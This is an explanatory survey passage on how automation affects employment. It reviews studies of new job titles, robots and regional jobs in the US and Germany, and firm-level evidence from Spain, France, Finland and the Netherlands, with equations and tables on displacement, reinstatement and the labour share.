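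The 2026 study used the language model GPT-4o to judge whether each of about 28,000 new titles was linked to technological change. The model classified 55 per cent as linked, and people who checked a random sample of 100 agreed with 95 of its answers. But the technology-linked titles have fewer workers on average than the other new titles. In 2011–2023 they accounted for 6.0 per cent of all workers, or a third of those in new work.

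This classification is rough because the model is given only a job title and its occupation, which don't show why the job appeared. For example, cheap air travel may have created the job of conference planner, but nothing in the title indicates this.

Autor and colleagues had already tested the influence of demand in 2024. They found that occupations exposed to Chinese imports gained fewer new titles after 1990. They also checked for an older trend, and the same occupations had not gained unusually few titles in the 1970s and 1980s, before the imports arrived. The result held after accounting for changes in the occupations' employment, so the imports seem to have reduced the variety of work as well as the amount.

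They also predicted how changes in the population's age would alter spending on different products. Occupations with 10 per cent more exposure to the resulting growth in demand gained new titles about 1.8 per cent faster over a decade, which is close to the estimate for augmentation. Demographic change helps explain new titles among housekeepers, waiters and practical nurses, while augmentation patents explain more of those among electrical engineers and computer systems analysts.

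Demand and technology may therefore each account for much new work. A study that counts every new job title as reinstatement by technology will overstate the reinstatement effect. Comparing occupations with different exposure to patents is a better way to measure it.

### Who does new work and what it pays

Whether new work makes up for replacement depends partly on who gets it. In the 2026 study, young and well-educated people were more likely to do new work, even compared with others in the same occupation, industry and county. From 2011 to 2023, people with a postgraduate degree were 2.9 percentage points more likely to be in new work than people who had only finished high school. City dwellers were slightly more likely to do it, and the self-employed less likely. Lin had earlier found that new work was most common in places that started with many graduates and a wide variety of industries.

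The workers who lose tasks to automation are often different people from those who get the new work. A clerk without a degree may gain little from new jobs for data specialists in another city, even if the number of jobs created equals the number lost.

People in new job titles earned about 17 per cent more than other workers in 2011–2023, but most of the difference came from the occupations in which new titles appeared. They earned 2.7 per cent more than workers in the same occupation, and 1.8 per cent more than workers in the same occupation, industry and county who had similar personal characteristics. In 1950 the gap with all these controls was 1.4 per cent. Lin had estimated a premium of 30 per cent or more for 1990 and 2000, but could only compare occupations with many new titles to those with few.

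The premium was larger for titles linked to technology, at 3.8 per cent, than for other new titles, at 1.0 per cent. It was also larger for more recent titles:

| When the title entered the index | All new titles | Linked to technology | Other new titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2018 | +4.7% | +9.1% | +3.0% |
| 1980–2000 | +1.6% | +3.9% | +0.9% |
| 1970–1980 | −0.8% | +0.2% | −1.3% |

The economists argue that new work pays a premium because few people have the expertise it needs at first, and that the premium shrinks as more people learn it. The table fits this explanation but does not prove it, because all the pay data come from 2011–2023. Jobs invented in the 1970s may never have paid especially well. The economists think this is less likely because the pattern appears both in work linked to technology and in other new work.

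If they are right, a single wave of new work raises its workers' relative pay for only a few decades. Keeping the premium would require a steady supply of new specialities.

The premium could also arise because the people who move into new work would have earned more anyway. To examine this, the economists followed 1.8 million workers from the 1940 census to the 1950 census. Of those in new work in 1940, 19 per cent were in new work again in 1950, compared with 7 per cent of the others. Those in new work in 1940 earned 1.0 per cent more in 1950 than similar workers, whether or not they were still in new work. Among people with the same pay in 1940, the difference was 0.7 per cent and barely distinguishable from zero.

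This is weak evidence that new work taught people skills with lasting value. The sample contains too few women, because the method of linking people across censuses relies on surnames. About a quarter of the 1950 earnings records also contain errors.

### Wartime factories

During the Second World War the US government paid for large new factories to make military goods. In the 2026 study, economists used these factories to test whether a sudden increase in demand creates new work. They compared counties that received a large plant with counties that had been similar in 1940 but received none, using a list drawn up by Garin and Rothbaum (2025).

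In 1940 the two groups of counties had almost the same share of workers in new titles. By 1950 the share was 0.35 percentage points higher in the counties with new plants, and 0.61 points higher within manufacturing. Most of the difference came from titles linked to technology. People already living in these counties in 1940 were 0.4 points more likely than similar people elsewhere to be in new work by 1950, so newcomers did not take all the new work.

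Total employment in the counties with plants grew by about 10 per cent more than in the others. Suppose a county would have had 1,000 workers without a plant, 72 of them in new titles, as in the country as a whole. With a plant, it would have had 1,100 workers, about 83 of them in new titles, so only about 11 of the 100 extra jobs would have been in new titles.

The new factories brought government orders and modern machinery at the same time. The comparison is good evidence that building them led to new kinds of jobs, but it cannot show how much of the new work came from the machinery and how much from the orders.

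### New work and AI

*Augmenting or Automating Labor?* (Marguerit, 2025) applied a similar approach to AI in the United States between 2015 and 2022. Marguerit measured each occupation's exposure to AI that substitutes for labour and to AI that improves what workers produce, and used new job titles to identify new work. The study used AI development in countries with few economic ties to the United States as an instrument, to separate the effect of AI from that of American demand.

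Automation AI reduced new work, employment and wages in low-skilled occupations, while augmentation AI led to new work and higher wages in high-skilled ones. The augmentation finding agrees with the longer historical record, but Autor and colleagues found no consistent effect of automation patents on new job titles. AI may differ from earlier technologies in this respect, or the effect may only be visible when low-skilled occupations are examined separately.

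The instrument would fail if the same events changed demand for an occupation in all these countries. The pandemic could have done this, as it disrupted work almost everywhere in the last three years of the data. The data also end in the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the results provide little evidence about generative AI.

Another approach is to count how many AI patents automate work and how many augment it. *AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap* (2025) reports an analysis of 24,758 AI-related patents filed over a decade, which found that automation dominates. The analysts judged this largely by whether the patents concerned predictable tasks that people do alone. But the same patent can automate one occupation and augment another, as with the data-security patent described earlier. A count also gives a patent that nobody uses the same weight as one that changes an industry. The figures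 may describe what inventors aim for, but they are poor evidence of how many jobs AI will replace or create.

Job catalogues are slow to record new work in AI. "Artificial intelligence specialist" has been in the census index since 2000, but the 2026 study could not identify any titles that appeared after 2018. *NLP Occupational Emergence Analysis* (2026) presents a faster method, which searches résumés from a job-search platform between 2022 and 2026 for groups of workers who start using the same vocabulary and have similar professional profiles. It does not rely on job titles or an existing list of occupations.

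Such a method could detect a new occupation years before the Census Bureau lists it. But people change their résumés to suit employers. A programmer who adds the latest AI terms may be doing new work or the same tasks as the year before.

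## Regional comparisons: what robots did to local employment

Patents and job titles show which occupations grow or shrink, but a welder who loses a job to a machine may find work in a different occupation. A count of everyone who works in an area still includes that welder if the new job is nearby. The best-known regional studies look at industrial robots. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, surveys robot suppliers every year and publishes counts by country and industry. It defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable and multipurpose machine. This definition includes robots that weld, paint or pack, but not cranes, lifts or textile looms.

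Industrial robots take over tasks that people did, so they almost certainly replace some labour. Regional studies measure how much employment falls as a result, and whether other jobs in the area make up for the loss.

### Estimating each area's exposure to robots

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compared 722 American commuting zones, which are groups of counties where most people both live and work. There are no counts of the robots in each zone, so they used a shift-share measure, which weights each industry's robot adoption by its share of the zone's jobs. They measured adoption in industry $i$ by the "adjusted penetration of robots", or APR:

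$$\text{APR}_i=\frac{\Delta M_i}{L_i}-g_i\,\frac{M_i}{L_i}$$

Here $M_i$ is the industry's number of robots at the start, $\Delta M_i$ is the increase, $L_i$ is its workforce in thousands, and $g_i$ is the growth of its output.

The last term subtracts the robots that an industry would have bought just to produce more in the same way. Suppose plastics factories start with 10 robots per thousand workers, raise output by 20 per cent, and add 8 robots per thousand workers. The rise in output accounts for 2 of those 8, so the adjusted figure is 6. In practice the adjustment makes little difference, because most industries had few robots in 1993.

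The United States had about 0.4 robots per thousand workers in the early 1990s and 1.4 in the late 2000s. Car makers owned 38 per cent of them, so exposure rose by 5 to 10 robots per thousand workers in some of the old industrial areas around the Great Lakes, but by less than 0.7 in many other parts of the country. The gap between Pittsburgh and Omaha was about one robot per thousand workers.

### Why the study uses European robots

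American firms may buy robots for reasons that also affect employment directly. If a union wins a large pay rise at car plants, the firms may buy robots and also hire fewer people for the remaining work. A researcher who simply compared regions would attribute all the lost jobs to the robots.

Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used robot adoption in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden as an instrument for adoption in the United States. A pay deal in Detroit might lead American factories to buy robots, but it gives Italian factories no reason to. If the same industries adopt robots in both countries, the likelier cause is that robots have become better at those industries' work. The five European countries were ahead of the United States in robotics, which Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute largely to faster-ageing workforces and a scarcity of middle-aged production workers. They left out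 Germany because it was so far ahead that its pattern of adoption seemed less relevant. They also used each zone's mix of industries in 1970, long before the robots arrived.

The instrument would be invalid if some other event affected the same industries in both Europe and the United States. Competition from China is an obvious candidate, but the manufacturing industries that adopted more robots tended to face a smaller rise in Chinese imports. Acemoglu and Restrepo also controlled for these imports.

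### Employment and pay in exposed areas

Between 1990 and 2007, in a zone with one more robot per thousand workers on the European measure, the share of the population with a private-sector job fell by 0.45 percentage points relative to other zones. Such a zone also had 1.15 more robots per thousand workers on a measure built from American data. Dividing the first figure by the second, as in the lottery example, gives an estimate that one more robot per thousand workers on the American measure lowered the employment rate by 0.39 percentage points ($0.45/1.15$). The same calculation gives a fall of 0.77 per cent in hourly wages.

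At that rate, employment in 2007 was 756,000 jobs lower than it would have been without the 120,000 robots added since 1993, a loss of about six jobs per robot.

Between 1970 and 1990, before the robots came, employment and wages in exposed zones followed about the same path as elsewhere. When Acemoglu and Restrepo dropped the ten most exposed zones, including Detroit, the estimated fall in employment became larger.

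Several results suggest that replacement started the decline. Manufacturing job losses were concentrated in the industries with the most robots, and welders, assemblers and machinists were among the occupations that lost most. Industries that adopted more robots also produced more value added, while their labour share fell by 0.8 percentage points for each additional robot per thousand workers. If falling demand had caused the job losses, these industries would have produced less. Investment in computers and in capital generally, which need not take over people's tasks, did not reduce local jobs or wages.

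Manufacturing accounted for only 0.16 of the 0.45-point fall in the employment rate. Most of the other losses were in areas like construction, shops and personal services. A hairdresser in one of these towns, for example, lost customers because the car plant was paying fewer people, not because a robot took over the work. Only about two of the six jobs lost per robot were therefore in manufacturing, so counting all six as replacement would overstate the replacement effect roughly threefold.

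The study found no occupation that clearly grew in exposed areas. These areas had more robot integrators, the companies that install, program and maintain robots. Their work counts as reinstatement under both definitions if its tasks are new, but any jobs they created were too few to offset the losses nearby. Other gains probably went outside the exposed areas. Non-wage income did not rise there, which suggests that many of the robots' owners lived elsewhere.

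When Acemoglu and Restrepo extended the study period to 2014, the estimated effect of robots on employment was about 40 per cent smaller and the effect on wages about 40 per cent larger. They suggest that some jobs came back as pay fell.

### From local to national effects

A regional study estimates an equation of roughly this form for each area $c$:

$$\text{change in employment}_c=\alpha+\beta\times\text{exposure}_c+\text{other factors}_c$$

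The coefficient $\beta$ measures how much worse exposed areas do than others. $\alpha$ includes any effect that robots have equally on every area, along with all other national trends, so nobody can tell how much of it is due to robots. The table shows three imaginary countries, each with one exposed region and one without robots.

| Effect of robots on every region | Jobs in the exposed region | Jobs in the other region | Difference |
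|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| A gain of 3 jobs | +1 | +3 | −2 |
| A loss of 1 job | −3 | −1 | −2 |

In the second country, robots make cars cheaper, and households everywhere spend what they save. Employment rises in both regions, but comparing the regions still gives −2. The comparison also gives −2 in the third country, although the total loss there is twice as large as in the first.

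Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model to estimate the nationwide part of the effect. In the model, zones sell goods to each other, so robots in Michigan lower prices for buyers in Florida, and households across the country share the income from capital. They took most of the model's numbers from other research. For example, they assumed that a robot does the work of three people and cuts the cost of the tasks it takes over by 30 per cent. They chose the two remaining values so that the model reproduces the local estimates of 0.39 and 0.77. These values describe how willing people are to work at different wages and how the cost of robot services changes as a zone buys more of them.

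For the country as a whole, the model implies that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the employment rate by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. That is about 3.3 jobs per robot, or 400,000 in total. (The 2017 working paper gave ranges of 0.18 to 0.34 points and 0.25 to 0.5 per cent, which is why different figures circulate.)

Acemoglu and Restrepo found that their results changed little when they varied the assumed values within a reasonable range, but they advise more caution about the national estimates than the local ones. They estimate the gain to other areas with the model because the regional data cannot show it.

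The model also has a fixed list of tasks, so it includes replacement and the productivity effect but not reinstatement. In the 2018 theory, cheaper labour encourages inventors to create new tasks, which could appear anywhere in the country. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that comparing commuting zones misses this response. If robots led to new work spread evenly across the United States, neither the comparison nor the model would capture it.

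### Germany: fewer factory jobs, more service jobs

In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) applied nearly the same method to 402 German counties between 1994 and 2014. They used robot adoption in seven other European countries as the instrument. Germany added about 4.6 robots per thousand workers over that period, several times the American increase. The most exposed places were Wolfsburg, Dingolfing-Landau and Ingolstadt, where Volkswagen, BMW and Audi have plants.

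Total employment in exposed counties did not fall relative to other counties. Each additional robot was associated with 1.7 fewer jobs in manufacturing and 2.0 more outside it. The table compares this with the American local estimate, which is split between manufacturing and other jobs using manufacturing's share of the fall in employment.

| Change in local jobs per additional robot | United States | Germany |
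|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | about −2 | −1.7 |
| Other sectors | about −4 | +2.0 |
| Total | about −6 | +0.3 |

Dauth and colleagues describe displacement in Germany as about 50 per cent smaller than in the United States, a larger gap than the table shows. On either figure, the two countries differ most in how employment changed outside manufacturing.

Nearly all the extra German jobs were in business services, which include information technology, cleaning and security. Hardly any were in restaurants, hotels or hairdressing, so the growth came mainly from spending by other firms rather than households. Many of these jobs could count as reinstatement under Hötte and colleagues' broader definition. It is impossible to tell how many would count under Acemoglu and Restrepo's narrower one, because the German data do not separate new kinds of jobs, such as a new type of software work, from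 additional jobs of an existing kind, such as security guard.

Some of the shift may be existing jobs reclassified from manufacturing to services. Suppose a car plant with 1,000 employees hands its cleaning to a contractor, which takes on the plant's 50 cleaners. The statistics then show 50 fewer manufacturing jobs and 50 more in business services, although the same people are doing the same work. Dauth and colleagues think automation may have sped up this kind of outsourcing, which was already growing in Germany. To the extent that it did, the figures overstate both the loss in factories and the gain in services.

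### Who adjusted in Germany

Dauth and colleagues used German social security records, which follow people from job to job, to trace the fall in manufacturing employment. Existing manufacturing workers in areas highly exposed to robots were more likely to stay at their original plant, but those who left had more trouble finding another manufacturing job. About half of the fall came from young people who would otherwise have started their careers in manufacturing, many of whom started in services instead.

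About three-quarters of the additional workers who stayed at their plant were in a different occupation by 2014, usually one with less routine work and higher typical pay. Dauth and colleagues describe this as workers taking over new tasks, but tasks that were new to these workers may have already existed in the economy. For example, a welder's move to quality inspection is not reinstatement in the narrow sense if inspection existed before.

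They also followed about 720,000 people who had worked in manufacturing in 1994. Over the next twenty years, someone in an industry at the 75th percentile of robot exposure earned less in total than someone at the 25th, by about 9 per cent of one year's pay, a difference that could not be distinguished statistically from zero. For machine operators, however, the loss was about 41 per cent of a year's pay. Losses among people whose tasks the robots took over are therefore not visible in either the German average or the German employment total.

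### Why the countries might differ

German employers find it harder to dismiss people. Each additional robot per thousand workers lowered manufacturing employment by 0.75 per cent in regions with weak unions and by 0.26 per cent in regions with strong ones. Workers in strongly unionised regions were also about twice as likely to stay at their plant because of robots. The estimates are too imprecise to establish that unions made the difference, and the regions may differ in other ways. But the explanation fits the contrast in services. Robots did not lead to mass layoffs in Germany, so shops and builders near the factories kept their customers.

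Exports may also have helped. The German service jobs appeared mainly in areas exposed to robots in car making, while robots in other industries reduced factory jobs without a similar gain in services. Germany sells many of its cars abroad, and a car maker with a world market can expand more when its costs fall, then buy more from nearby firms. This productivity effect might be weaker in a country with the same robots but fewer foreign customers.

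Making robots may also create jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that Germany's exports of robotics parts per worker were more than six times those of the United States. Work at robot makers would count as reinstatement under the broad definition, but the regional estimates include it only if the makers are near the factories that use the robots.

The studies also cover different years, but the German result is unlikely to depend on the choice of regional boundaries. Merging the counties into 141 commuting zones gave a similar result.

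### Comparing industries across countries

Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at Work*, used the same robot counts to compare industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. They based their instruments on the assumption that industries with more of the tasks robots are good at were more likely to adopt robots. They estimate that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, or roughly 5 per cent over the period. Robots also lowered the industries' output prices.

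This is direct evidence for the first steps of the productivity effect, which researchers mostly have to infer in regional studies. Graetz and Michaels found no significant fall in total employment, but the share of work done by low-skilled people fell.

An industry comparison and a regional one include different jobs. An industry comparison counts the jobs car makers add when cheaper cars sell better across the country, but it leaves out the hairdresser near the plant who loses customers, because hairdressing is a different industry. This could explain part of the gap between Graetz and Michaels' result and the large local losses in the United States, but not all of it, because Acemoglu and Restrepo also compared American industries and found that those with more robots lost jobs. Employment was about 0.75 per cent lower for each additional robot per thousand workers.

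The lack of a significant effect across 17 countries could also result from averaging different national effects. Dauth and colleagues point out that a total near zero can consist of large losses and equally large gains.

### Splitting the effect into three channels

*Racing With or Against the Machine* (Gregory, Salomons and Zierahn-Weilage, 2022) studies "routine-replacing technological change", meaning digital technology that takes over tasks with fixed rules, such as bookkeeping or repetitive assembly. This is a broader group of technologies than robots. The 2016 version covers 238 regions in 27 European countries between 1999 and 2010.

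Gregory and colleagues built a model of each region's demand for labour and used it to separate three channels:

| Channel | What happens | Acemoglu and Restrepo's term | Hötte and colleagues' term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Firms use machines or software in place of people for routine tasks | Replacement | Replacement |
| Product demand | Costs and prices fall, sales rise, and firms hire | Productivity effect | Reinstatement or real income effect |
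| Local spillovers | People with higher incomes spend more on services near home | Productivity effect | Real income effect |

The second channel is trade between regions. If a factory in northern Italy cuts its prices, it may sell more in Austria, and the new jobs appear wherever the extra goods are made. The 2022 version focuses on this channel. By modelling it, the economists can add up the effects for Europe as a whole, which a simple comparison of regions cannot do.

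Gregory, Salomons and Zierahn (2019) find that replacement was strong in Europe over these years, but that higher product demand created more jobs than were lost, so employment grew on balance. None of the three channels involves new tasks, so in their account technology raises employment without any reinstatement in the narrow sense.

Gregory and colleagues showed in 2016 that the positive total depends on who receives the gains and where they spend them. Suppose a technology takes over the work of 10 people in a region, and lower prices bring in enough orders to employ 8. If the machines' owners live in the region and spend their profits there, local shops and restaurants might hire another 5 people, for a net gain of 3 jobs. If the owners live abroad and their spending supports only 1 local job, the region has a net loss of 1.

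Economists can observe that a region has a lot of routine work, but they rarely know where the owners of its machines spend their money. The effect of that spending on local employment is therefore harder to estimate than the amount of replacement.

### Too few industries

The American study covers 722 commuting zones, but their exposure to robots is calculated from figures for only 19 industries. Zones that make cars all have the same figure for robot adoption in the car industry, so they are not separate tests of how robots affect employment.

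The car industry's share of local employment explains 67 per cent of the variation in exposure to robots between zones. Acemoglu and Restrepo used a test by Goldsmith-Pinkham, Sorkin and Swift that measures how much each industry contributes to a shift-share estimate, and cars had a weight of 50 to 90 per cent. They acknowledge that their results may therefore be sensitive to other shocks in car-making areas.

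One test measured exposure to robots in car making separately from exposure in all other industries. Among similar commuting zones, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the employment rate by 0.46 percentage points when the robots were in car making and by 0.37 points when they were in other industries. This is good evidence that the job losses were not confined to the car industry. The estimates also held up after controlling for exports from Germany, Japan and South Korea, which compete with American cars.

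The estimated effect depends somewhat on the other controls. Textiles, paper and printing had adopted few robots and were shrinking quickly for unrelated reasons. Without a control for these industries, areas with few robots look worse, and the estimated effect of robots on employment is about 30 per cent smaller.

Shared industries also make the results less certain than they seem. Standard methods treat areas as independent once they are far enough apart, but employment in car towns in Michigan and Tennessee may rise and fall together. Adão and colleagues proposed a correction for this in 2019. The German study estimated that employment fell by 0.47 per cent in manufacturing and rose by 0.72 per cent in other sectors. The correction raises the standard error from 0.16 to 0.29 for manufacturing and from 0.33 to 0.46 for other sectors, so neither estimate is clearly different from zero.

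The German total is also uncertain. The wider of the two margins of error that Dauth and colleagues report runs from a loss of about four jobs per robot to a gain of more than four. This range includes the American national estimate of 3.3 jobs lost per robot, but not the local estimate of six. A correction similar to the one that widened the German margin made no systematic difference to the American results. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute this to having already controlled for the main industry shocks.

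### What the robot counts leave out

The robot counts have gaps. About 30 per cent of the robots in the data for the American study were not assigned to an industry, so Acemoglu and Restrepo distributed them in proportion to the rest. They also scaled up three years of growth to represent fourteen, because the figures for American industries start only in 2004. The instrument uses European counts, so random errors in the American counts should not bias the main estimates much.

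Counting robots also treats them all as equal, although average prices ranged from about $44,000 to $88,000 across industries. Weighting robots by price gave similar results.

A more basic limitation is that neither study observed which factories had robots. Both assumed that car makers in every area bought the same number per worker. Suppose a new plant in Tennessee has 200 robots per thousand workers, while an old plant in Ohio has none and is losing jobs because it cannot compete with the Tennessee plant. Both areas would receive a score based on the national average, and the regional estimate would count Ohio's losses as an effect of robots. That would be correct in a sense, but no robot would have taken over a task in Ohio. Distinguishing jobs lost to robots within a plant from jobs lost to competitors that use robots requires records of which firms bought them and what happened to their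 competitors.

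## Firm and worker records: what happens after a firm automates

Some countries have records of which firms use robots. Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2021), in *Robots and Firms*, used a survey of Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Firms that had adopted robots by 1998 increased their employment by more than half over the next 18 years, while firms that never used robots cut theirs by more than a fifth.

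Job growth at firms that buy robots looks like the opposite of the job losses in American commuting zones, but it isn't evidence about replacement until economists account for two problems. Thriving firms are more likely to buy robots, and firms with robots may win orders from firms without them.

### Comparing adopters with similar firms

A typical event study of firms estimates an equation like

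$$\ln(\text{employment}_{jt})=\alpha_j+\kappa_t+\sum_{\tau\ne\tau_0}\beta_\tau\,D^{\tau}_{jt}+\varepsilon_{jt}$$

$D^{\tau}_{jt}$ equals 1 if firm $j$ adopted the technology $\tau$ years before year $t$. The term $\alpha_j$ absorbs anything permanent about the firm, such as its size, and $\kappa_t$ absorbs whatever happens to all firms in that year. The coefficient $\beta_\tau$ measures how much the gap between adopters and other firms has changed since a base year $\tau_0$, usually before adoption. If adopters grow from 50 to 60 employees (20 per cent) and other firms from 40 to 42 (5 per cent), the estimate is roughly 15 per cent.

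The firm effect $\alpha_j$ does not correct the comparison if adopters were already growing faster. Koch and colleagues found that Spanish firms whose output was one standard deviation higher when they entered the survey were 7 percentage points more likely to adopt robots later. Exporters were a further 3 to 5 points more likely to adopt. At a given size, firms with a larger share of graduates were less likely to adopt, probably because robots could do less of their work.

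To correct for this, Koch and colleagues estimated each firm's probability $p$ of adopting robots from its recent sales, growth, productivity, exports and similar characteristics. They then gave each adopter a weight of $1/p$ and each non-adopter a weight of $1/(1-p)$. A non-adopter that had an 80 per cent chance of adopting robots counts five times, while one that had a 20 per cent chance counts only 1.25 times. After weighting, the two groups are similar, at least in the characteristics that the survey recorded.

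By this method, robots raised a firm's output by almost 25 per cent within four years and its employment by about 12 per cent. Without the weights, but with controls for the firm's earlier characteristics, employment rose by 11 per cent. The survey asked about robots only every four years, so some firms may have had them for up to seven years. Labour costs as a share of the value of production fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. Koch and colleagues found that computer-aided design and computer-controlled machine tools also raised employment, but only robots significantly lowered the labour cost share. That is what one would expect if robots took over more tasks than the other technologies did.

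As a check, Koch and colleagues tested whether firms that would have robots four years later were already producing more. In the simplest comparison, these firms' output was about 7 per cent higher. Adding controls reduced the gap to 5 per cent, which could be due to chance. With the weights, the gap was again about 7 per cent, with a margin of error that just included zero. They take this as a sign that they had dealt with selection reasonably well, but the evidence is weak because the weights made the estimate less certain without reducing the gap.

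### Machines that improve for reasons outside the firm

Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand, and Product Market Dynamics*, studied French manufacturers between 1995 and 2017, some of which imported their machines. To isolate investment that didn't depend on a firm's own prospects, they used changes in its foreign suppliers' market shares as an instrument. Suppose one French firm has always bought from a German machine maker and another from an Italian one. If the German maker gains market share in the rest of Europe, its machines have probably become better or cheaper, which gives its French customer a new reason to invest.

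A firm that used 10 per cent more automation equipment because its suppliers had improved employed about 3.7 per cent more people, and its sales rose by about the same percentage. Wages did not change measurably, and the labour share fell. These estimates depend on the assumption that firms with improving suppliers were not already doing better for some other reason. Aghion and colleagues checked whether the improvement in suppliers predicted earlier changes in employment and sales, and found no sign that it did.

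The equipment in the study ranges from robots to conveyors and knitting machines. Some of it takes over people's tasks, and some replaces older machines that were already doing the work. In the task model, the second kind raises the demand for labour without replacing any workers. The gain in employment is an average over both kinds, so it could be positive even if the machines that take over people's tasks reduce employment.

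Aghion and colleagues also ran event studies on a much larger group of firms, using the value of all their industrial machinery. Employment rose after these firms invested, including among unskilled industrial workers. Job creation and job destruction within the firms also increased. A firm that simply expanded with the same mix of work would have little reason to destroy more jobs, so the rise in job destruction suggests that the machines changed which tasks people performed.

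### Grants for machinery in Finland

Finland has a rough counterpart to the imaginary lottery for software subsidies described earlier. Small manufacturers there can apply for EU-backed grants to buy new machinery. Grants average about €80,000 and typically cover 15 to 35 per cent of the cost. *Winners and Losers of Technology Grants* (Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri, 2025) compares firms that won a grant with firms that applied and lost, using data from 1994 to 2018. Because all the applicants planned to invest, this comparison removes much of the difference between firms that buy machines and firms that don't.

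Officials rejected about 15 per cent of applications, sometimes because the local budget had run out or a document was late, and sometimes because the firm owed taxes or was being restructured. Firms rejected for tax debts or restructuring might have shrunk anyway, so Hirvonen and colleagues used the officials' written evaluations to estimate each applicant's chance of approval and compared firms with similar chances.

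Winning a grant raised employment by 23 per cent, or about four people at a firm with 18 employees, the average in the study. The estimate was almost the same with and without the adjustment for the written evaluations, and was 22 per cent when Hirvonen and colleagues compared the winners with similar firms that had never applied. Revenue also grew, but productivity, the labour share and the workforce's level of education did not change measurably.

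This is strong evidence that the grants did not reduce employment at the firms that got them. It is weaker evidence of what happens when a firm automates on a large scale. A modest grant mainly affects firms that were already close to investing, and most of the recipients made specialised parts in small batches, where there is less to gain from automating than in mass production.

### Gains at rivals' expense

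Two firms make the same product and employ 100 people each. One buys robots, cuts its price and wins some of its rival's orders. The rival needed 12 people to fill those orders, but the adopter needs only 10 because robots do part of the work. The adopter now employs 110 people and the rival 88.

A study of the adopter alone would report a gain of 10 jobs, and a comparison between the two firms would report a difference of 22, because the other firm lost 12. Total employment across both firms has fallen by two. It could still rise if the lower price brought in enough customers who are new to the market, since their orders would not be taken from another firm.

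Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, combined French customs records, tax files, a government survey and information from robot suppliers, and found that 598 of 55,390 manufacturers had bought robots between 2010 and 2015. These were only 1 per cent of firms but had 20 per cent of the workers. Their employment, measured in hours, grew by about 11 per cent more than that of other firms in the same industry and area. When larger firms were given more weight, the difference was about 5 per cent.

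To find out what happened to rivals, Acemoglu and colleagues calculated how much each firm's sales overlapped with those of robot adopters. Two firms that mainly make car parts can differ in this overlap if only one also sells in a market with many adopters. When adopters' share of a firm's markets rose by 10 percentage points, the firm's employment fell by 2.5 per cent. Its labour share did not change, which is consistent with the firm losing orders but producing in the same way.

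They then added up the two effects. For an industry with 1,000 workers in which firms employing 200 of them adopt robots, the estimates imply

$$\underbrace{+7}_{\text{adopters' own gain}}\;\underbrace{-\,39}_{\text{losses to competitors}}\;=\;-32\ \text{jobs}$$

or a 3.2 per cent fall in employment.

The size of the fall is uncertain. The margin of error around the estimate of 39 lost jobs runs from about 6 to 72, and the estimated total fall shrinks to about 1.2 per cent when the comparison uses broader industry categories. When Acemoglu and colleagues compared whole industries, those with 20 points more robot adoption had 1.4 to 2.9 per cent lower employment, depending on the method, but none of these estimates was clearly different from zero.

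The French robot study does not use an instrumental variable, and Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that firms with better prospects may be more likely to adopt robots. This could bias the total in either direction. If adopters would have grown anyway, their gain from robots is smaller than 7 jobs. Their rivals would also have lost some orders to them without robots, so the figure of 39 for rivals' losses is too high as well.

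In Spain, Koch and colleagues found that firms without robots lost about 10 per cent of their jobs when robot users' share of the industry's sales rose from zero to half. They did not combine these losses with the job gains at firms that used robots to calculate a total for the industry.

Aghion and colleagues also found that a firm's investment in automation reduced its competitors' employment. But when they repeated the analysis for whole industries, 10 per cent more automation raised employment by about 9 per cent, or 6 per cent without counting firms that opened or closed. The rise was confined to industries facing heavy import competition. In other industries, investment had no clear effect on total employment, although the firms that invested still grew.

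Their explanation is that in industries open to trade, many rivals are abroad. A French factory that cuts its prices takes business away from factories in other countries, and French statistics record the jobs gained in France but not the jobs lost elsewhere. Total employment across all countries could therefore fall even though it rises in France. A similar advantage may have helped German car makers in the regional comparisons.

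Foreign competition explains why results differ between industries, but it probably does not fully explain why the two French studies disagree. One study covers robots over five years, while the other covers more than twenty years and a wide range of machinery, including machines that do not take over any new tasks.

| Country and technology | Employment at firms that invest | Labour's share of the firm's income | Rivals or the whole industry |
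|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, robots | +11 to 12% | Falls (measured as a share of production) | Firms without robots lose jobs |
| France, robots | +5 to 11% | Falls | Industry loses about 1 to 4% |
| France, automation equipment | +3.7% for 10% more equipment | Falls | Industry gains where imports compete |
| Finland, machinery grants | +23% | No measurable change | Not estimated |

### Large firms and the falling labour share

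Firm records also help show whether a falling labour share comes from automation or from the growth of firms that always paid workers a small share of their income, which industry accounts cannot do. In French manufacturing, the labour share fell by 0.93 percentage points between 2010 and 2015, even though it rose at the average firm. The fall came entirely from low labour shares becoming more concentrated among the largest firms.

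About 80 per cent of that change came from robot adopters. These firms were already large before they bought robots, but their labour shares were about the same as other firms'. After adoption, their labour shares fell by roughly 3 to 4 percentage points relative to other firms. Replacement explains this fall better than a long-standing advantage such as a famous brand. Higher markups could still have contributed. Adopters that exported seem to have cut their prices, but if their costs fell by more, part of the saving went to profit.

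### The people who already worked there

A firm's headcount can rise while many of its workers lose their jobs. Koch and colleagues cite an example from Denmark, where Humlum (2019) found that firms with robots increased their output but replaced production workers with engineers and technicians.

*What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025) follows individual workers in the Netherlands, where firms in both services and manufacturing report how much they spend on automation. Most of this spending comes in bursts, so a year of unusually high spending can be treated as the time when a firm automates. Bessen and colleagues compared people who worked at a firm before such a burst with similar people whose employers automated some years later. Because both groups worked for firms that automated at some point, the comparison is less affected by differences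 between firms that automate and firms that don't.

After a firm automated, its existing workers became more likely to leave. Over five years they lost, on average, wages equal to 9 per cent of one year's earnings, or €3,600 for someone earning €40,000 a year. The average includes all existing workers, and most of them may have lost nothing. If the whole loss fell on one worker in ten, each of those workers would lose €36,000.

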